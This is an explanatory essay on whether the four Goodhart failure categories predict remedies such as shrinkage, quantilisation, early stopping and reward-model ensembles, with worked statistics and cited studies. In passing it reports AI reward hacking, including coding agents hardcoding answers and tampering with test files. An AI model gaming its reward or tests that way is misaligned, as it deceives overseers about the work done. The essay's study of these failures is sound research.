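# Do the Goodhart categories predict which countermeasure will work?

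## What does it mean for a kind of failure to predict its remedy?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers start using it for control. Writers on public policy have since applied the law to schools that drill pupils for a test, and AI researchers have applied it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

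The goal, G, is what the decision-maker wants. The proxy, M, is the measure the decision-maker optimises instead, usually because nobody can observe G directly. Optimisation pressure is how hard the decision-maker searches through options, or changes them, to raise M. If a basketball club wants good players and signs tall ones, skill is its goal and height is its proxy. The club applies more pressure when it measures ten thousand people than when it measures ten.

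Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) proposed at least four mechanisms by which proxies fail under optimization pressure and suggested ways to mitigate each. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave the four kinds more formal definitions. Many readers have concluded that knowing which kind of failure you have tells you which fix to use.

### The four kinds

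Garrabrant illustrated all four categories with basketball. Height correlates with ability, yet the best player when he wrote was only 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. This is regressional failure, in which choosing a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has favorable noise, so its G will predictably fall short of its M. The link between height and skill hasn't changed, but a club that relies on it will expect too much of its tallest recruit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four because every inexact measure suffers from it.

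Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8′11″ (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A basketball club that extrapolated from ordinary tall men to Wadlow would commit an extremal failure, in which optimisation reaches a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Garrabrant also gave an abstract version, in which the goal G and the proxy M tend to rise together in a bell-shaped cloud of points, and every point outside a large circle around the centre is deleted. Suppose we draw some of the remaining points and keep the one with the highest M. At first, drawing more points improves both G and M. With enough draws, the chosen point reaches the edge of the circle and moves along it towards the point with the highest M, where G is only average. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes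 of extremal failure. The decision-maker may have learned too simple a relation, such as a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Or the relation itself may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance.

In a causal failure, an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practising, which improves their skill (the proxy) but not their height (the goal). Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three routes, in which the decision-maker acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on a link between them, or on the proxy directly, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. Causal failure differs from regressional and extremal failure because the decision-maker changes something, whereas the other two can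 arise from merely choosing among existing options. It can happen even when the decision-maker has made no mistake about the world. A developer who builds many windmills in a windy area, for instance, alters the wind there, so the measurements used to choose the area no longer hold.

Finally, in an adversarial failure, another agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy or what it selects, as when an aspiring professional lies about his height. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such an agent may work through any of the other mechanisms, by pushing the choice to an extreme, making the ordinary noise worse or intervening on a cause. The adversarial kind therefore differs from the rest in who causes the failure, and the underlying arithmetic may be the same. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category is too broad to be of much use. It is also awkward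 to apply to the teacher who rewrites grades. Manheim and Garrabrant class her act as causal if she is the one whose goal counts, and treat it as a different case if she is an agent working under somebody else's measure, although the gradebook looks the same in both cases.

### The remedies

Garrabrant's first advice on regressional failure is to keep choosing the option with the highest score, which is still the best bet if noise is the only problem, but to expect less of it than the score suggests. A decision-maker who controls the choice of proxy can pick one that correlates more closely with the goal. One who needs an accurate forecast can use one proxy to choose and a second, with independent errors, to estimate what the choice is worth, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some data for testing.

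He recommended quantilisation and regularisation for extremal failure. Quantilisation picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted set of options instead of taking the very best, and regularisation adds a penalty for extreme solutions. Both methods allow a high proxy value while staying fairly close to the cases where the proxy has worked.

For causal failure, Garrabrant first suggested sampling instead of intervening, which means choosing among things by their scores without changing those scores. Picking the algorithm that does best on some test inputs is safe in this respect, because picking it does not alter its performance. When the decision-maker has to intervene, he advised using statistical methods to infer the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal.

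He had much less to offer on adversaries. Employers can keep a proxy secret so that staff cannot game it, but he doubted that secrecy would hold against a superintelligent opponent. His other idea, which he said was not a good plan but "just all I have", was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that opponents have no room to add anything. If the proxy is reaching Mars as fast as possible, a plan that secretly includes somebody else's project takes longer and is not chosen. As he noted, the winning plan would also involve accelerations that kill the passengers, which is an extremal failure.

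The 2018 paper defines the kinds and their subtypes and notes that they "often occur together", but it doesn't list remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, again pairs kinds with remedies, with some changes. The remedy for regressional failure is a Bayes estimate, which combines the noisy score with prior knowledge of what values are typical. Extremal failure is paired with quantilisation, and causal failure with correct reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently. Adversarial failure has no settled remedy. The essay also acknowledges that the Bayes estimate would answer extremal failure "in principle", given a prior that anticipates the strange cases, so one remedy could cover two kinds.

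These suggestions fall into four families. Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of its group, and pulls noisier estimates harder. Conservatism limits choices to cases where somebody has checked the proxy, or penalises distance from those cases. Causal modelling predicts what an intervention will change. Security engineering means designing the measure on the expectation that somebody will attack it, and secrecy is the simplest example. A matched remedy is the one that the categories assign to a failure: shrinkage for regressional, conservatism for extremal, causal modelling for causal, and security engineering for adversarial. A generic remedy is one that a decision-maker can try without classifying the failure: a better proxy, less optimisation, or a check on the goal itself.

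Remedies matched to one kind of failure are less distinct from generic ones than they look. Garrabrant's remedy for regressional failure, a tighter proxy, is generic. Quantilisation is a careful way of optimising less, which is also a generic remedy.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that knowing the category of a failure is enough to choose the remedy. Someone who has established that a failure is extremal can use conservatism and ignore the other three families of remedies. The weak form is that knowing the category only helps the decision-maker judge which remedies to try first, and they still have to test them.

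*Goodhart Taxonomy* does not assert the strong form, although its layout, with a "Mitigation" passage under every kind, suggests it. *Embedded Agency* comes a little closer, warning that the four kinds work in very different ways and that solving some of them does not solve the rest. It also gives the weak form some support by saying that the kinds tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, the amount of optimisation pressure is a hint about which kind to look for.

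Claims that a kind of failure predicts its remedy are common, and they aren't limited to the four Goodhart categories. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the training environment is too loose. It argues that designers generally have to revise the reward in the first case and usually have to repair the environment in the second. It adds that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments define a task together.

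Four tests decide whether either form of the claim deserves belief.

If a kind of failure predicts its remedy, the remedy should help that kind more than it helps the others. Showing that conservatism improves extremal cases is not enough, because it might improve the other cases just as much. A doctor has a reason to find out whether an infection is bacterial or viral before prescribing antibiotics, which only work on bacteria, but not before prescribing paracetamol, which lowers a fever in either case. If conservatism is like paracetamol, it may be an excellent remedy, but the categories don't help us choose it.

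A decision-maker also has to be able to recognise the kind of failure before trying the fix. Otherwise the label only describes, afterwards, which fix happened to work. Garrabrant's causal kind has this problem. He tells it from the others by whether the failure disappears when one samples instead of intervening, but sampling is also his first remedy for it, so making the diagnosis means trying the remedy. Data may not distinguish the kinds either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied optimisation against a reward model, a model trained on human preferences whose score is then used to train or select AI outputs. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments. People also don't always mean the same thing by the labels. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies them to coding agents,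 calls a failure regressional when a correlation degrades under pressure, which sounds a good deal like Garrabrant's extremal kind.

Choosing a remedy by category should also work better than using a generic one, such as stopping optimisation sooner or inspecting the outputs that matter, even after counting the time classification takes and the errors it introduces. Otherwise a team has little reason to classify the failure first. This is a hard test for conservatism, which closely resembles the generic remedy "optimise less".

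Choosing a remedy by the kind of failure must also work in mixed cases, where two or more kinds occur together. These are probably the norm, since regressional failure is present whenever the proxy is inexact. The remedies can conflict. Garrabrant advises taking the top score when noise is the only problem, but avoiding scores that are too high when extremes are the problem. A decision-maker who faces both can identify both correctly and still get incompatible advice. A similar difficulty arises with the categories in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey concludes that developers have to combine limits on how far a model drifts with repairs to the reward, because less optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation.

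### The four-by-four experiment

Together, the tests imply an experiment in which researchers would build clean examples of each failure, apply every remedy to each example, and see whether the matched remedies work best. The table sets out this design, and its cells contain predictions based on the arguments so far, not measurements.

| Failure | Shrinkage | Conservatism | Causal modelling | Security engineering |
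|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Matched: corrects the forecast, may leave the choice as it was | Costs something: the top score is still the best bet | No gain: nobody intervenes | No gain: nobody games the score |
| Extremal | Helps if prior knowledge covers the extreme range | Matched | Helps if the model covers the extreme range | No gain; a simple proxy pushed hard makes it worse |
| Causal | No gain: the action still misses the goal | May limit the damage by keeping interventions moderate | Matched | No gain: there is no opponent |
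| Adversarial | Little gain: the error is deliberate | Helps where the manipulation sits at extreme scores | Helps where the agent works through a causal route | Matched |

The strong form looks doubtful even in theory, because the countermeasure might help in five of the twelve unmatched cells. It would take measurements to tell whether countermeasures still work better in the matched cells.

The rows are not hard to construct, because Manheim and Garrabrant give a toy model for each. For regressional failure, the proxy M is the goal G plus normal noise. For extremal failure, G is M plus one constant up to some threshold and M plus a different constant beyond it. For causal failure, the experimenter sets M directly. For adversarial failure, a second agent sees which proxy the decision-maker has chosen, then selects to serve its own aims. More realistic versions would use trained AI systems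 and a gold reward, a score that stands in for the true goal so that the experimenter can see how optimisation affected that goal.

Deciding what to measure is harder. One candidate is the normalised drop height from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Let f(λ) be the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a system earns when it optimises the proxy with pressure λ, and let λ* be the pressure at which f peaks. The drop height is f(1) − f(λ*), so a system whose true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5 scores −0.3. This measure suits extremal failure very well. It would miss ordinary regressional failure, because in the simple noise model the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, so there is no drop to repair. The harm is that the decision-maker expects too much, so a fair experiment must also measure the gap between the G expected and the G achieved.

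Shrinkage sometimes improves the choice as well. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which true values vary around zero with a variance of 1, and an instrument adds or subtracts 10 at random. A reading of 10.5 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, and a reading of −8 means a true value of 2, so the option with the lower reading is better. Shrinkage will therefore look better in an experiment that builds the regressional row from this case than in one that uses normal noise.

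The table also has to be compared in both directions, across kinds of failure for each remedy and across remedies for each kind. Suppose, to invent some figures, that conservatism recovers 60% of the loss in extremal cases and 50% in every other row, while no other remedy recovers more than 40% anywhere. Conservatism then helps most with its own kind of failure, as the categories predict, but the label is useless for choosing a fix because conservatism is the best remedy in every row. The strong form requires each matched remedy to be the best in its own row, while the weak form requires only that it rank near the top more often than chance would predict.

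The remaining tests require more work. Someone who does not know how each case was built has to label it before any remedy is applied. The three generic remedies and an untreated control bring the number of columns to eight. Mixed cases add rows, and there are eleven ways to combine two or more of the four kinds.

No study seems to have crossed the four kinds of failure with the four remedies. In 2026, nine searches of the main preprint archive for computer science and one of the wider web found none. Studies that use other categories don't usually report results for each remedy by category either. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) sorted reward hacking into six categories and tested four fixes and a combination of them. It reported total reductions of 28.1% to 47.8% for the single fixes and 54.6% for the combination,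 which don't show whether any fix suited any category. The totals also call for some caution, because Shihab and colleagues describe the test conditions as favourable.

The study closest to this design is *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), which measured two kinds of hack, hardcoding and tampering with test files, under four conditions in eight AI models. The most effective condition, a policy combined with an escalation channel, cut the overall hacking rate from 23.6% to 5.3%. Hardcoding fell from 50 cases to 4, but tampering fell only from 35 to 15. So the kind of failure did predict how well the fix would work. Knowing the kind of failure would not obviously have changed the choice of fix, though, because the combination gave every model its lowest overall rate. Two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining hacking, and with so few cases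 left it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to tampering and how much to those two models.

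## Does shrinking estimates fix selection on noise?

Shrinkage has an exact formula, and technology companies have tested it on real experiments. Of the four pairings of failure and remedy, this one should be the most likely to hold up.

### The formula and the curse

Suppose the goal G is normally distributed across the options with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy M is G plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². A decision-maker sees a score m and wants to estimate G.

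Her prior is what she believes about G before she sees the score. Here it gives a true value g a probability density proportional to exp(−g²/2). If the true value is g, the density of a score m is proportional to exp(−(m − g)²/2s²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives exp(−½[g² + (m − g)²/s²]). Collecting the terms in g and completing the square leaves a normal curve with variance s²/(1 + s²) and this mean:

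E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + s²)

If the error variance is 1, she should halve every score. If it is 0.25, she should keep four-fifths of each score, and if it is 4, one-fifth. If the options' average is not zero, she should keep the same fraction of each score's distance from that average.

Estimates need this correction even when each of them is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why with three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates each one with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and picks the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

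The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), which replaced the results of a faulty simulation, reports a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98% over the same range.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine the estimates with a prior and rank the options by the result. Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he and his co-authors used the same approach in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

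### Forecasting the winner and picking it

A decision-maker may want a correction to give her an accurate forecast for the option she has chosen, or to help her choose a better one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) connects these two goals with a simple identity. Suppose a company tests two web pages and launches the one that scores 10. Its true value is 6, and the other page's is 7. The winning score is 4 above the true value of the launched page and 3 above that of the best page. The difference of 1 is the regret, which is what the company loses by launching the wrong page. Lowering the forecast from 10 to 6 makes it accurate, but the company still loses 1 because it launches the same page.

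Shrinkage reduces regret only if it changes the order of the options. Suppose two options score 3 and 2. If both have an error variance of 1, they shrink to 1.5 and 1.0 and stay in the same order. In this model, equally noisy options always keep their order because the formula divides every score by the same number. If instead the 3 comes from a rough test with an error variance of 4 and the 2 from a careful test with a variance of 0.25, they shrink to 0.6 and 1.6. The order flips, and a decision-maker who switches to the option with the lower raw score gains 1 on average. School rankings raise the same issue, since small schools have noisier averages.

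A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A player who picks the highest label, 60, gets fewer coins than one who picks the 50.

Shrinkage avoids the trap even if the player does not know how many coins to expect. The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so nearly all the spread is noise. The player should keep only about 7% of each label's distance from the average of 48.6. This shrinks the 60 to 49.4, so the player should choose the box marked 50. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the labels.

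The difference is larger for the instrument in *Embedded Agency* that adds or subtracts 10 at random. With two options, choosing the higher raw reading gives an average true value of 0.28, while choosing the higher Bayes estimate gives 0.56. With ten options, the averages are 1.12 and 1.54.

But this gain depends on knowing the unusual shape of the error distribution. A decision-maker who knew only that the error variance was 100, and assumed a normal distribution, would divide every reading by 101 and make the same choice as before. *Embedded Agency* notes more generally that a Bayes estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice, since it has no more information than the proxy supplies.

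### Tests on real experiments

Online companies run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and launch the version that does best. Researchers who study these tests call the optimizer's curse the winner's curse.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on 167 experiments at Meta, which had tested each change again on a later, separate sample. They measured how far each forecast fell from the second result. The average error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates. Ordinary shrinkage, with one prior for all the experiments, reduced it by 12% to 1.121, and their hybrid method reduced it by 21% to 1.012. Even a perfect forecast would have shown some error, because the second results are also noisy. They give no margins of error for these averages, and they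 were testing a method they had designed.

The hybrid method shrinks extreme results less than ordinary shrinkage does. If the error variance and the assumed variance of the true effects are both 1, ordinary shrinkage turns scores of 2 and 10 into 1 and 5, while the hybrid turns them into 1.1 and 9.6. This helps when a few product changes have very large effects. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations of that situation, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction because it pulled down the real successes. The hybrid would be the wrong choice if the errors were heavy-tailed and the most extreme scores were mostly error. To choose between the methods, a team therefore has to know whether its extreme scores are mostly error or mostly real effects.

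These results concern only the forecast, but Berman and colleagues also studied the choice of version. They simulated experiments with two versions of a product and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each setting 20,000 times. When the versions really differed, no correction beat picking the one with the higher raw score. Shrinking two scores towards their average can't change the winner, since the higher score stays above the average.

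Some corrections made the choice worse. Sample splitting chooses using only half the data and keeps the other half for estimation. With 40 participants and a true gap of half a standard deviation, Berman and colleagues' formula implies a 6% chance of picking the worse version using all the data and a 13% chance using half of it.

They then matched the simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform where most comparisons involve small or null effects. They again recommended choosing by the raw scores, but using empirical Bayes shrinkage for forecasts with the least squared error and cross-fitting for the least biased forecast of the chosen version's performance. Cross-fitting uses one half of the data to choose a version and the other half to estimate its performance, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. It is a version of the generic advice to take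 a second measurement with independent errors.

Another correction needs no prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) uses the fact that a winner's score must exceed the runner-up's. Berman and colleagues explain that the winner's possible scores therefore follow a normal curve with the lower part cut off, from which an analyst can calculate an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. When the top options nearly tie, the margin of error can become infinite, so Andrews and colleagues offer a hybrid that limits it, using a cautious interval that holds for all the options at once.

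The hybrid still relies on normal errors with a covariance that the analyst knows or can estimate, as *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), its guarantee holds on average over all possible winners but not for each particular winner. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid's intervals too wide in their simulations. The hybrid also corrects only the forecast and does not change the choice.

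The best evidence that shrinkage improves decisions comes from experiments that continue after the first results arrive. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) examined seventeen large Facebook experiments from 2017. Shrinkage lowered the average squared error of the estimates. It also improved decisions when an algorithm used the estimates to choose which versions to show the next users, because it concentrated further testing on versions close to the best.

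### Demski's retraction

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but adds that the calculation is often too hard to carry out and that the result can be trusted only if the prior gives the truth some probability, which statisticians call realizability. The calculation is easy for an A/B test, where the formula takes one line, but in machine learning it is often infeasible to use Bayes' rule to work out how well a model will do on new data.

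Abram Demski, who wrote the essay with Garrabrant, later withdrew the claim that Bayes' rule fully beats even regressional failure. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) considers what it means for disappointment to be predictable. A decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule can't expect to be disappointed under her own prior, but that prior may be wrong. Suppose she thinks the error variance is 1 when it is really 4. She shrinks each score of 3 to 1.5, but those options turn out to be worth 0.6 on average. If her model treats the variance as known, she can see this happen a thousand times and still forecast 1.5.

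Demski's alternative is calibration, meaning that nobody could systematically improve the forecasts by adjusting them according to their size. If the outcome keeps turning out to be 0.6 when the forecast is 1.5, a calibrated forecaster starts to forecast 0.6. Bayesian methods guarantee calibration only if the prior covers the truth. Demski thinks calibration addresses much of regressional failure but does not remove extremal failure, because a forecaster has few past cases of extreme values to learn from.

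Demski also argued against a broader use of Bayes' rule, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed as an answer to Goodhart's law. An AI system would assign a probability to each of several goals people might have and maximise the weighted average. Demski objected that an average of somewhat wrong goals is another somewhat wrong goal. Suppose the true goal has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each. An option worth 0.5 on all three goals averages 0.5. An option worth 1 on both wrong goals and nothing on the true one averages 0.6, so the system chooses it. By Demski's rough analysis, the system is certain to take account of the true goal only if that goal's probability is above one-half.

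Armstrong agreed in the comments that the approach needs realizability, but he thought he could ensure it. He defines human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so the right answer is among the candidates by definition. He added that the one-half threshold holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key feature would be enormously bad for people, the system would usually protect it. In the example above, if the second option were worth −5 on the true goal instead of 0, its average would fall to −1.4 and the system would reject it. This is a good reply if the designers know which losses are enormous. Armstrong and Demski eventually agreed that this information reduces the problem but may not remove it.

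Another commenter argued that an uncertain AI system would ask its overseers before acting, since their answer would be very valuable whenever the candidate goals conflicted. Demski answered that asking has downsides, so at some point the system would stop and optimise whatever mixture of goals was left. He also addressed why an overestimate matters if the top-scoring option is still the best one. He granted that a correction applied at the last step can't change a decision if it preserves the order of the scores, but a correction needn't preserve the order. For example, if options forecast above 0.99 turn out to average 0.5, a calibrated forecaster will prefer an option forecast at 0.989.

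David Manheim, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the four categories, agreed that Armstrong's approach could not fully fix regressional or extremal failure, but defended it for causal failure. Suppose a decision-maker doesn't know which of several measures causes the goal and which merely correlate with it. If she optimises a mixture of them, raising the true cause will probably raise the others too, while raising a mere correlate won't raise the cause, so the mixture favours the cause. Demski doubted that this holds without further assumptions. A system that gives equal probability to wanting paperclips and wanting staples has no reason to make something that serves as both if plain paperclips are more efficient. Manheim replied that causal structures are a special case, because the right one is more likely than most to raise all the measures. He was unsure how to test this on random causal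 graphs, but thought it would be interesting to try.

*AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through the regressional case with toy models. It confirms that a decision-maker with the ideal prior avoids predictable disappointment. A decision-maker with an estimated prior is maximising a proxy for the ideal calculation, so Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. The team suspected that putting a further prior over the priors would not help.

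This dispute bears on whether shrinkage suits regressional failure more than the other kinds. The one-line formula does, because it corrects for random error but can't help a school whose teacher has rewritten the grades. Broad Bayesian reasoning is much less specific to regressional failure. As Demski points out, a prior that covered every possibility would also account for extreme cases and adversaries. That would be an excellent remedy, but a decision-maker wouldn't need to classify the failure before using it.

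### Shrinking or measuring again

The simple normal model allows a direct comparison between shrinking and the generic alternatives, a tighter proxy and a second measurement. Suppose there are ten options, and the goal and the error each have a variance of 1. The table gives the model's averages, assuming that the decision-maker has the right prior and that any second measurement has an independent error with the same variance as the first.

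| What the decision-maker does | True value of the winner | Forecast for the winner | Average squared error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the top score at face value | 1.09 | 2.18 | 1.86 |
| Shrinks the scores | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| Measures the winner again and uses only the new score | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Measures the winner again and shrinks the average of both scores | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
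| Measures all ten again, averages and shrinks | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.33 |

Shrinkage forecasts very well, with half the squared error of a fresh measurement and no need for new data. Its weakness is the prior. If the decision-maker has the error variance wrong, her forecasts are all off in the same direction, whereas the errors of fresh measurements tend to cancel out over many decisions. This matters to a company that adds up the gains from a year of launches.

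Shrinking the estimates doesn't improve the choice when all of them are equally noisy. In this model, the winner's average true value is 1.54 (the average highest value among ten standard normal draws) times the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Shrinking doesn't change that correlation. Measuring every option twice raises it from 0.71 to 0.82, and a less noisy proxy would also raise it.

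Measuring more also has limits. Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested a cheaper approach, spending the extra effort on the options that look best. Repeating a measurement also helps only if the errors are independent. A basketball club that measures a player's height twice gets the same number, and to learn whether he can shoot it would need a different proxy, such as a trial game. Shrinkage works without a new proxy, provided the club has records of how skill varies with height.

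A team that correctly labels its failure as regressional still has to choose among countermeasures. Berman and colleagues compared corrections on seven targets, including bias, squared error and regret. Every case they studied was selection on noise, yet no method was best on all seven targets. They concluded that the correction should depend on what the decision-maker wants and on how far apart the options are. The label is a good reason for a team to shrink its forecasts. If the team wants to pick a better option, it should first check whether some of its scores are noisier than others. If they aren't, it should spend its money on measurement.

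## Does staying close to familiar cases prevent failures at the extremes?

Better measurement does not help a decision-maker who searches beyond everything she has measured. The truncated bell curve in *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows how a proxy can fail there. To put numbers on its example, let the goal G and the proxy M each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose every point more than 3 units from the centre is removed. Points with M = 1 have an average G of 0.80. The average rises to about 1.45 near M = 2.1, then falls to 1.28 at M = 2.5 and 0.58 at M = 2.9. At the highest possible score, M = 3, the only point has G = 0.

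The fall in G comes from the circular boundary. At M = 2.9, an ordinary bell curve would predict a G of 2.3, but no point inside the circle with that M has a G above 0.77. Garrabrant notes that without the circle, the extremal failure disappears and only the regressional one remains. The danger is easy to miss because only about one point in a million has an M above 2.9.

Quantilisation, the best-known form of conservatism, comes with a guarantee.

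### How quantilisation works

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed quantilisation in 2016. The decision-maker starts with a trusted distribution, a source of options they would be fairly content to draw from at random, such as the plans experienced staff usually propose. The decision-maker ranks these options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction f. In the truncated bell curve, a random pick from the top 10% has an average G of about 1.2, and one from the top 1% averages about 1.4. The point with the highest proxy value among several billion would have a G close to 0.

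The guarantee depends on the average overestimate, c. For each option in the trusted distribution, take the amount by which M exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and average these amounts. Picking from the top fraction f makes each option there 1/f times as likely as it was before, and makes every other option impossible. Any harm hidden among the options can therefore become at most 1/f times as likely:

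expected overestimate ≤ c / f

If c is 0.01, picking from the top 10% gives an expected overestimate of at most 0.1, and picking from the top 1% raises that limit to 1.0. If the goal and the proxy both run from 0 to 1, the overestimate can't exceed 1.0 anyway, so the second limit is uninformative.

The limit can be reached. Suppose one option in a hundred is a cheat with a proxy score M = 1 and a true value G = 0, and the proxy is exactly right about all the others, which score below 1. The average overestimate is then 0.01. The cheats rank highest, so a random pick from the top 10% is a cheat one time in ten, and a pick from the top 1% is always a cheat.

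This also shows why the risk level f is hard to set. If scores in the trusted distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction f has an average M of 1 − f/2, so the decision-maker can count on an average G of at least 1 − f/2 − c/f. With c = 0.01, this guarantee is highest at f = 14%, where it is 0.86. But c depends on the goal, which she usually can't observe, so she has to estimate c by checking the goal on a sample of options. If one option in a hundred is a cheat, a check of 100 random options finds no cheats 37% of the time, and she may then choose an f that is far too small. She therefore needs one of the generic remedies, a check on the goal itself, before she can set up conservatism.

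Another objection is that a good trusted distribution can be hard to find. Records of what people have done include their bad habits and leave out good ideas nobody has tried. Narrowing the distribution keeps out more of the strange cases the decision-maker wanted to avoid, but it also limits what she can gain. For a chatbot, the obvious candidate is the language model before it was trained on the reward model, but its outputs include plenty of text that nobody would endorse.

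The guarantee also covers only one choice. A system that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as the trusted distribution would. If a harm requires ten unusual actions in a row, the limit on each action offers very little protection. The decision-maker could apply quantilisation to whole plans instead, but then she would need a trusted distribution over plans.

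### Early stopping, pessimism and ensembles

Several machine learning methods rely on staying close to familiar cases. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. One such method, early stopping, ends training before the policy has fully optimised the proxy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested how often stopping early would help. It used small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and paired each true reward with proxies that ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, stopping early could not have helped and might have lowered the true reward. These proportions depend on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so we can't infer from them how often real proxies fail.

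The paper also gives a geometric explanation. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then turns and moves along the face. Before the first turn, training also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. After a turn, it may not. If a designer knows that the true direction is within 30° of the proxy's, then any step within 60° of the proxy's direction won't lower the true reward, and she can stop when the next step would turn further than that. The paper derives an early stopping method that provably avoids a drop in the true reward. A designer who underestimates the angle between the rewards may still stop too late.

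Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Its estimates for actions missing from the record are guesses, and if it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) lowers the estimates for actions missing from the record. This is a good remedy for a shortage of data, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan point out in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that reward hacking is a different problem, because the reward itself is wrong and more data won't correct it.

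An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. The designer can use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Designers hope the models will agree about familiar outputs and disagree about strange ones, so that disagreement marks where the proxy is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported that this helps. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The models can also share a mistake. If the human raters all preferred longer answers, every model may overrate a very long answer, and there is no disagreement to penalise.

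Later work has used ensembles as a baseline. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained a language model against a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 15.97 before training and 16.12 after training with an ensemble. Two methods that limit how far the model moves from its starting point reached 16.32 and 16.51. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with better reward models as the proxy and a distance limit to control how strongly training optimizes it.

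### Which distance to limit

A designer who wants to stay close to familiar cases has to decide what "close" means. Chatbot developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, this penalty did little more than early stopping would, and it can fail altogether when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For a system that takes many steps, the usual form of the penalty compares the actions the trained and original policies would take in each state.

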